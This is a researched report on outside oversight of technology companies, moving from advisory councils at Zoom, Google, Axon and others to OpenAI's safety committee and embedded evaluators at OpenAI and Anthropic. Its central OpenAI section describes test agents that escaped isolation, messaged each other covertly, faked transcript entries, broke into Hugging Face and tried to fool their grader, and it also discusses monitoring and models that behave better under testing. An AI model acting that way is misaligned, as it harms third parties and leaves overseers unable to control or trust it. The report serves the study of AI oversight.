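The other well-known outside bodies at technology companies had no binding powers, so their influence depended on who else was pressuring the company.

**Zoom** hired an outside advisor during a crisis. Its video service grew from about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to 200 million in March 2020, as the pandemic closed offices and schools. Strangers broke into meetings, and journalists found that Zoom could decrypt calls it described as end-to-end encrypted. On April 1 the chief executive, Eric Yuan, stopped work on new features for 90 days so engineers could concentrate on security and privacy. A week later Zoom hired Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as an advisor and set up a council of security chiefs from other companies, including HSBC.

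Zoom strengthened its encryption within two months and began to offer real end-to-end encryption in October. But it had turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default before Stamos arrived. In June it planned to offer end-to-end encryption only to paying customers, and Stamos publicly explained why. Zoom dropped that restriction after privacy groups protested. New York City had also told its schools to stop using Zoom, and some large companies had banned it. The advisors probably helped Zoom choose good fixes, while customers gave it the reason to hurry. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission soon required Zoom to get an outside security assessment every two years, so the changes did not depend on the advisors staying.

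**DeepMind**, the AI company that Google owns, appointed a panel of unpaid reviewers in 2016 as it was starting a health business. It was not responding to a crisis, but one soon followed when journalists revealed that a London hospital trust, the Royal Free, had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for an app that warned doctors of kidney injuries. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law. The reviewers had their own budget and could publish what they liked. They paid for security tests of the app, criticized the original agreement with the trust, and warned that the public would worry about DeepMind's ties to Google. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the app's team would move into Google, which was close to what the panel had worried about. The panel had no effective way to object, and it ended with the move.

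**Google's** council lasted nine days. The company announced the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, to advise it on the ethics of AI. The closest thing to a crisis beforehand was a 2018 employee revolt over military work, which had led Google to publish a set of AI principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one council member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Employee opposition led Google to dissolve the council on April 4, before it had met or given any advice.

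**Axon**, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018 without any particular crisis. The board had the clearest success of the five. In June 2019 it recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology made more mistakes with women and people of color. Axon agreed not to sell it, which meant giving up a possible product.

In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to put such drones in schools. The board objected publicly the same day. Within days Axon had paused the project and nine of the board's 12 members had resigned.

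**Twitter** formed its Trust and Safety Council in 2016, after years of complaints about harassment but no single scandal. The council eventually included about 100 organizations with expertise in subjects such as child safety, suicide and human rights. It could comment on new rules and features but not block them. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he promised to set up a new council and to make no major decisions about content before it met. He restored Donald Trump's account after a poll of users, without having set up the new council. In December three members of the old council resigned, and four days later Twitter dissolved it by email, shortly before a scheduled meeting.

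| Body | Did it follow a crisis? | What could it stop? | What happened to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes | Meta's decisions in the cases it heard | Still working, with funding through 2028 |
| Zoom's advisor and council | Yes | Nothing | A regulator's order took over part of the job |
| DeepMind's health reviewers | No, but one soon followed | Nothing | Ended when the business moved to Google |
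| Google's AI council | Only loosely | Nothing | Dissolved after nine days |
| Axon's ethics board | No | Nothing formally, though Axon gave up face recognition on its advice | Nine of 12 members resigned |
| Twitter's council | No single one | Nothing | Dissolved after a change of owner |

Axon's board was not appointed in response to a crisis, yet it persuaded the company to change more than most of the other boards did, possibly because it gave its advice on face recognition before Axon had a product to defend. A board appointed after a scandal usually arrives when the company has already built the product that caused it. With so few cases, this explanation is only a guess.

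### When does resignation work?

Advisors who cannot give orders can still resign, and the company may fear the publicity. Resignations seem to have had some effect at Axon. Smith mentioned the departing members in the statement pausing the drone project, so he knew they were leaving when he made the decision. But the press and the public had also reacted badly to the idea of armed drones in schools, and nobody can say how much the resignations added.

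Resigning probably had a better chance of working at Axon than it would at most companies. Axon sells to police departments, which answer to city councils, and an ethics board helped reassure those councils. The members also left over one project that the public could easily understand, and they could point to a recent vote against a milder version. Most of them resigned together, so Axon could not dismiss the departures as one person's grievance.

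The three members who resigned from Twitter's council drew attention to their complaints but didn't change what the company did. Musk had bought Twitter partly because he disliked its approach to moderation, and he did not want the council's approval. The members lost nothing by resigning, since the council ended four days later. At Google, the member who withdrew made the council look weaker but did not change the company's AI work.

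Even when advisors change a company's decision by resigning, they can't use that pressure again. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which removes the most effective critics. Axon soon had a new advisory group, whose members it chose. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list, the kind of product that the old board had persuaded the company to give up. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on that board, objected that there had been too little public debate and outside vetting. Because he was no longer on the board, he had to raise his objection with reporters and could not ask Axon for its test results as an advisor.

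A threat to resign usually influences a company more than the resignation itself, provided that the company believes the threat and hears it before committing itself. Members of Axon's advisory board had voted against the smaller trial, but Smith made his announcement anyway, so either he did not expect them to leave or he did not mind. A clearer warning might have worked better. Members can also publish their disagreement and stay, as the same board did on the day of the announcement. This causes some of the embarrassment that resigning would, and the members keep their access.

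Auditors have an advantage over ethics advisors when they resign. If the auditor of a company listed on a US stock exchange resigns, the company must tell investors within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. Investors treat this as a warning. An ethics advisor who resigns gets attention only if a journalist is interested, and may have signed an agreement not to discuss the reasons.

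In 2021, the members of Meta's Oversight Board could have put serious pressure on Facebook by threatening to resign together, because the company badly wanted someone else to share responsibility for the Trump decision. A mass resignation now might instead spare Meta from deciding what to do with the board after 2028. The members who stayed after January 2025 have at least been able to order posts removed, question the company about its account bans, and keep asking for the election figures.

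## What did OpenAI change after its safety crises?

OpenAI has tightened its safety practices after each of its crises and has given outsiders a larger role in them. But most of the evidence for these changes comes from OpenAI itself, and many of them are hard to attribute to a particular outsider. A committee of directors can stop OpenAI from releasing a model and has formally asked for a delay twice, but the company's most serious known accident, in July 2026, mainly involved a model it never meant to release.

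### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors owed their duty to a mission instead of to investors. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits everyone. On November 17, the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

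The directors had a vote on who ran the company, but they could not enforce the result when the staff and the main investor opposed it.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about product safety. Altman rejoined the board, and OpenAI added three other directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The public never saw the firm's full findings. Because the review was about the dismissal, it revealed little about the quality of OpenAI's safety work.

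### What can the Safety and Security Committee stop?

In May 2024, the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee later that month, but its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions.

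Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that in September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of the board with the authority to delay launches. Altman left the committee, and its members are independent directors rather than outside advisors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members at the time were Adam D'Angelo, the only director who had voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

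The committee's position became stronger in October 2025. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, which the nonprofit still controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. Several of the concessions concern the committee:

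- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not investors' returns.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the company's board meetings.
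- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

Formally, this is more power than any of the technology councils had. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decision about a post, but it has no authority over product launches.

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. "Many other times" it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back. Sworn testimony is better evidence than a press release, but Kolter did not say which models were late, for how long, or what OpenAI fixed in the meantime. The delays therefore show that the committee changed what OpenAI did, but not that any model became safer.

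Not For Private Gain also found reasons to doubt that the committee can see enough. Its members work part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff, whereas HSBC's monitor had almost 300 people. The committee can presumably question OpenAI's safety staff of about 200, but they work for the company it oversees. At the time of the review, all the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The contract that defines the committee's approval right isn't public, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as "safety and security".

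### The council on well-being

OpenAI's next group of outside advisors had no such powers. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. In October, with regulators also asking about chatbots and children, the company announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Its eight members mostly study technology's effects on mental health or children. Critics noted that none of them specialized in suicide prevention. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its own decisions.

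There is some evidence that OpenAI took the council members' advice. OpenAI said it consulted several of them while designing its parental controls, including on the wording of alerts to parents. But it launched the controls a month after the lawsuit and two weeks before it announced the council, so the lawsuit is more likely the reason it introduced them.

The best-known disagreement was about erotic content. On the day OpenAI announced the council, Altman said that ChatGPT would soon allow erotic conversations with verified adults. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the council's members had strongly opposed the plan at a meeting in January, and that OpenAI had still intended to go ahead. Later in March, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. Employees and investors had reportedly objected too, so the council's opposition may not have been the deciding factor.

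OpenAI has kept adding protections for young users, including a set that its *Safety* news page lists for October 30, 2026. Not For Private Gain rated the company "partially compliant" with its promise to the attorneys general to reduce risks to teenagers, and pointed to a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its agents' behavior. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood studies how to keep control of AI that may be working against its users. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried out the investigation.

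METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model. Many had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat on it.

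OpenAI gave the researchers unusually good access for outsiders at an AI company, but it set the limits. On July 29 the two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents had been told to do, how they had reasoned, and whether they had hidden their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The review covered June 26 to July 13. The researchers took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the data.

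The researchers were originally due to spend two days on site, and they started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check whether the data was complete, they took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had the records of the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

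Greenblatt later wrote that the team's understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" during the last of the extra visits (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, three respected researchers might have published a different account, with no way of knowing how much they had missed.

### What the investigators could not settle

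Some of the gaps came from the amount of material. Three people working for six days each had to review about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of words long or close to it. They left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies had made up about 5% of the attackers. METR acknowledged that these agents had made mistakes, tended to accept the attackers' version of events, and might have lied without anyone noticing. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained small entries that the attacking agents had faked.

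Other gaps came from the terms. The researchers could not run the internal model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it away, from its own researchers too. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also agreed not to examine:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how the behavior had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
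- how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems
- whether the company's investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

The outsiders who knew the Hugging Face break-in best had agreed not to look for a wider pattern, and that limit soon looked like a problem. Two weeks after the report came out, Reuters reported that researchers had found messages from OpenAI's agents on more than 10 previously undisclosed websites, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI replied, perhaps correctly, that its wider review had found nothing as severe as the break-in.

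OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent.

Promontory hid its client's changes from the regulator, whereas METR published the terms, marked where it had paraphrased, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. It also kept passages that must have embarrassed the company. The researchers stood by their conclusions, but admitted that their worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in again had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Even an unpaid investigator has a reason to soften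 a report if it needs the company's permission to investigate next time. Cotra herself has said that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies volunteering this kind of access.

### How OpenAI told the story

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. It ran to 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside researchers' work informed its analysis and that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance and did not vouch for it.

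OpenAI's account covers a longer period and more of its own failures. Agents left the first known message for one another on May 12. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI restarted tests on July 7 after a partial repair, and did not realize its agents had attacked Hugging Face until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in.

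The outside report covers the agents' reasoning much better than OpenAI's technical report does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. The second omission matters more because, by his reading, staff saw the message board more than once and chose not to stop the work or tell their superiors. Nobody outside OpenAI has published an examination of why.

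OpenAI and METR also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI said that a primary driver of the incident was agents looking up solutions online, though it also described their efforts to satisfy the program that would grade them. METR thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal answers. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the grader.

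### Which promises has OpenAI kept?

OpenAI made most of its promises in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, and in its account of the incident eight days later. It was responding both to the incident and to its finding that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training a model by rewarding successful attempts.

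| Promise | Known progress |
|---|---|
| Pause reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | OpenAI says that it paused for two weeks |
| Hold back the largest planned training run until there is more evidence that models behave as intended | Still on hold on August 26, but apparently running again by August 28 |
| Isolate test environments from the internet and from each other | Required by August 18, but OpenAI was still building some of the new environments on August 26 |
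| Monitor the reasoning of capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests | In force by August 18, according to OpenAI |
| Alert staff to dangerous behavior, and pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | In force by August 18, according to OpenAI |
| Set clearer rules on who must pass on a warning and who can stop a run | Under way in August; on November 9 OpenAI announced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads |
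| Train agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust other agents' unauthorized orders | Under way in August |
| Rewrite the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety rules | Not finished when Not For Private Gain reviewed it in September |
| Let outside evaluators work inside the company | Started in November with four organizations |

The new monitoring is probably the most important change. Before the incident, OpenAI already monitored much of its research, but not the tests that went wrong. It estimates that the new system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so the commitment is expensive as well as visible. The company also says that its current monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That result may overstate how well the monitor would catch new kinds of misbehavior, because OpenAI had improved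 its monitoring methods with this incident in mind.

The Preparedness Framework is the clearest case of OpenAI being late on a promise. OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards for the most dangerous level of ability before any model reached it. In August, it treated Astra as having reached that level, but it had not updated the framework since April 2025. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as the framework required, and told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model in early September. The committee has the final say on releases, but there is no public account of what it asked for in this case.

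Nearly all of these changes count as adopted advice at best, because OpenAI is reporting on itself. It is also unclear how many of them came from anyone's advice. CrowdStrike and other advisors helped the company identify changes, but the public doesn't know which ones. METR had agreed not to assess the repairs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed the measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Even so, the break-in and Astra's abilities probably did more to bring them about than any outsider did.

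Adam Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR.AI, thought the measures were probably enough for the current generation of agents if OpenAI carried them out well, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. He was less sure that OpenAI could keep up as its models improved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes a fuller system of containment and monitoring, but this is again the company's own account.

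### A critic joins the committee

The Safety and Security Committee's role in these events is mostly unknown. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but did not say whether anyone had told it about the warnings in May and June. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September. The committee is best known for its power over releases, which was of little use here because the model that led the attack was not going to be released. The agreements with the attorneys general also mention model development, so the committee may have had the authority to stop the tests, but its members could have used it only if they knew something was wrong.

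On September 9 the nonprofit added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. While at OpenAI, Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of such a catastrophe at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He said that he was not endorsing OpenAI by joining, and that people should judge AI companies by results they can check from outside.

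A company interested only in its reputation would be unlikely to choose someone who says this about it. Christiano also gives the committee expertise that its lawyers and executives lack, much as Frank Bowman did for BP's board when he joined it after Deepwater Horizon. Christiano arrived sooner after OpenAI's accident than Bowman did after BP's. If Christiano sits only on the nonprofit's board, his appointment also fulfills OpenAI's promise to the attorneys general to appoint a second director with no seat on the company's board.

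Christiano has a possible conflict of interest, because he also advises the US government body that tests AI models. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reported that he would keep that job but stay out of model evaluations and matters involving OpenAI. It is too early to tell what effect he has had, since he joined the board three months ago and Gallo and colleagues measured the effect of board changes over years.

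### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not connect the firings with METR. The first reports had suggested that some of the information had gone to an outside safety organization, according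 to *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

The researchers answered on October 8 in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each had a different explanation:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote elsewhere. According to the letter, the company was still working out its policies for the investigation at the time, and he had tried to follow them.
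- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He said that senior people knew about this, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang said that the company blamed her for opening an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported the mistake within minutes.

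All three denied leaking a story about Astra's reasoning becoming harder to monitor.

The two sides may disagree more about what the rules were than about what happened. Korbak could have been fired for the way he spoke to METR and also, in OpenAI's view, for breaking a policy on sensitive information. A company has to be able to punish staff who disclose its secrets, and an investigation involving unpublished reasoning from secret models includes many secrets. But if the policies were as clear as OpenAI says, it could publish the part that covers talking to outside investigators. The researchers asked for roughly that, and publishing it would help current employees whichever side is right about the firings.

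They also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from people with a grievance, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. They also feared that the company would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, but this has not happened. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR as one of the first four organizations in the program.

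OpenAI's employees might also become less open with METR, which would be harder to see. METR learned how OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by asking the company's researchers, and those conversations helped it get the fuller set that changed its conclusions. HSBC's monitor reportedly missed an internal investigation because the bank "waited to be asked". An OpenAI employee who watched METR's main contact leave the building with a security guard might also decide to wait.

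## What can evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI see and publish?

Six people from METR can see nearly as much inside Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment team, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the report METR published in November 2026. Four organizations have narrower access at OpenAI, and one of them is already arguing publicly with the company about how narrow its access is. None of these evaluators can make either company change anything. The programs are less than three months old, so there is little evidence yet of what they have achieved.

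### Why work inside the company?

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

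Tests of a finished model miss some risks. A company often uses a model internally long before releasing it, and a scheming model could do harm during that time, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Nobody can learn about these procedures by questioning the model. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

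The older arrangements also gave companies a lot of control over what evaluators published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside groups tested early versions of GPT-5, in some cases with access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI reviewed and approved the groups' write-ups for confidentiality and accuracy. Under its contract excerpts, anything an unreleased model produces is confidential, and so are the contract's terms, which means an evaluator who signed couldn't freely tell readers what it had agreed to.

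Outsiders still had some influence. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it estimated how dangerous somebody could make the model by retraining it. Outside reviewers spent several weeks on the method, and OpenAI says their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI also recorded which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected others. But OpenAI chose the question, and the reviewers relied on the evidence it gave them.

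### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that asked every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that each company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and said Anthropic would grant this access without waiting for the other companies.

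Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, both companies also promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

The Accord is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge, because a company can work with an outside evaluator without letting it see much. When OpenAI announced its program in November, it presented the program as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from the stronger promise.

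### Who are the evaluators?

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed on October 15 and announced the METR team. It also named SecureBio, which has a virology test for AI models, as an evaluator, and said Anthropic was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire examines the calculations inside them.

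The table compares the main programs. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Evaluator | Staff and duration | Scope | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with ongoing access promised | Risk assessments | METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Five-year investment plan | Attempts to make models misbehave, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | Anthropic pays |
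| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers | – |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Monitoring and debugging of training | – |
| METR at OpenAI | – | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | As at Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No payment, but OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace |

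Accenture's position is the most awkward. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture uses Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, more than any other customer does. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money and says that neither exists yet.

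Accenture probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's money. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But PwC was also too large to depend on any one client, and it still softened a report for a Japanese bank. The staff who manage an account want to keep it even if the firm could easily afford to lose it.

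Goodfire's job looks more like engineering than oversight. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this resembled contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but the public shouldn't expect it to act as a check on the company.

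### What can they see and publish?

| Evaluator | Systems | Contact with employees | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems | Employee-like access | Its risk assessments | Anthropic can remove non-public information |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Direct | No agreed standard | No agreed standard |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | People on an approved list | Two reports | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
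| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | – | Findings as the work goes on | – |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of a model from one training run, with transcripts and monitoring records | – | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | – | One report, on released models only | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |

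Among the arrangements whose terms are reasonably clear, METR's at Anthropic gives evaluators the broadest access. METR's staff have company computers and a place to work, and their permissions nearly match those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

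METR also has considerable freedom within its narrower job at OpenAI. It can set its own priorities, search the records of the chosen training run, and experiment on versions of the model that OpenAI saved during the run. In the summer, by contrast, it had to agree on a list of questions about the Hugging Face incident before it started.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for Transluce's access, which Transluce says is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

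The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was internal, so if Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, its public report would have to leave it out.

But Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the group of directors who can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The complete findings could matter more than the public report, because they would give the committee an account of OpenAI's alignment tests that OpenAI had not written or edited. The committee's members otherwise seem to depend on OpenAI's staff for information.

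Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, although they have not settled the details. A follow-up is sensible if the first six weeks go well, but the prospect of one also gives Transluce a reason to temper any criticism in its first report.

### What if an employee reveals something?

OpenAI keeps a list of employees Apollo may discuss the work with. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to talk to people not on the list.

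A second rule covers what Apollo can do with the answers. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, which is a formal statement confirming it. Suppose an engineer knows that someone switched off the monitoring of a training run for three days, and wants Apollo to know:

1. If the engineer is not on the list, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before they can really talk. The company would then know who had come forward, and many people would decide to keep quiet, especially after the October firings.
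2. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can hear the whole story but cannot yet publish it. It asks OpenAI for an attestation.
3. If OpenAI confirms the story, Apollo can include it in a report, although OpenAI may still ask to remove confidential details.
4. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for its own proof. Monitoring records are among the things OpenAI promised to provide, and a three-day gap in them would establish the fact without the engineer.
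5. If Apollo cannot get those records, it can tell the public that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions. It could not report that the monitoring was off.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken, know only part of a story or have a grudge, and an evaluator should not publish rumors. A careful newspaper would also look for a second source, but it doesn't usually need the company's permission to do so, whereas OpenAI controls both the list of employees and most of the records that could confirm what they say. TD Bank's monitor has much more freedom and can take signs of new misconduct straight to prosecutors.

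A refusal may also be hard to interpret. OpenAI might decline to confirm a story because it is false, a trade secret, or embarrassing. A refusal will look suspicious if OpenAI confirms nearly everything else Apollo asks about, but readers will learn very little from any one refusal if OpenAI declines routinely.

### The right to describe what is missing

Apollo Research, METR and Transluce can all publicly describe the limits of their work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

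This improves on the contracts that OpenAI described in 2025, which made their own terms confidential. A reader who knows that a company removed the main evidence for a conclusion can trust the conclusion less, or ask why the company removed it.

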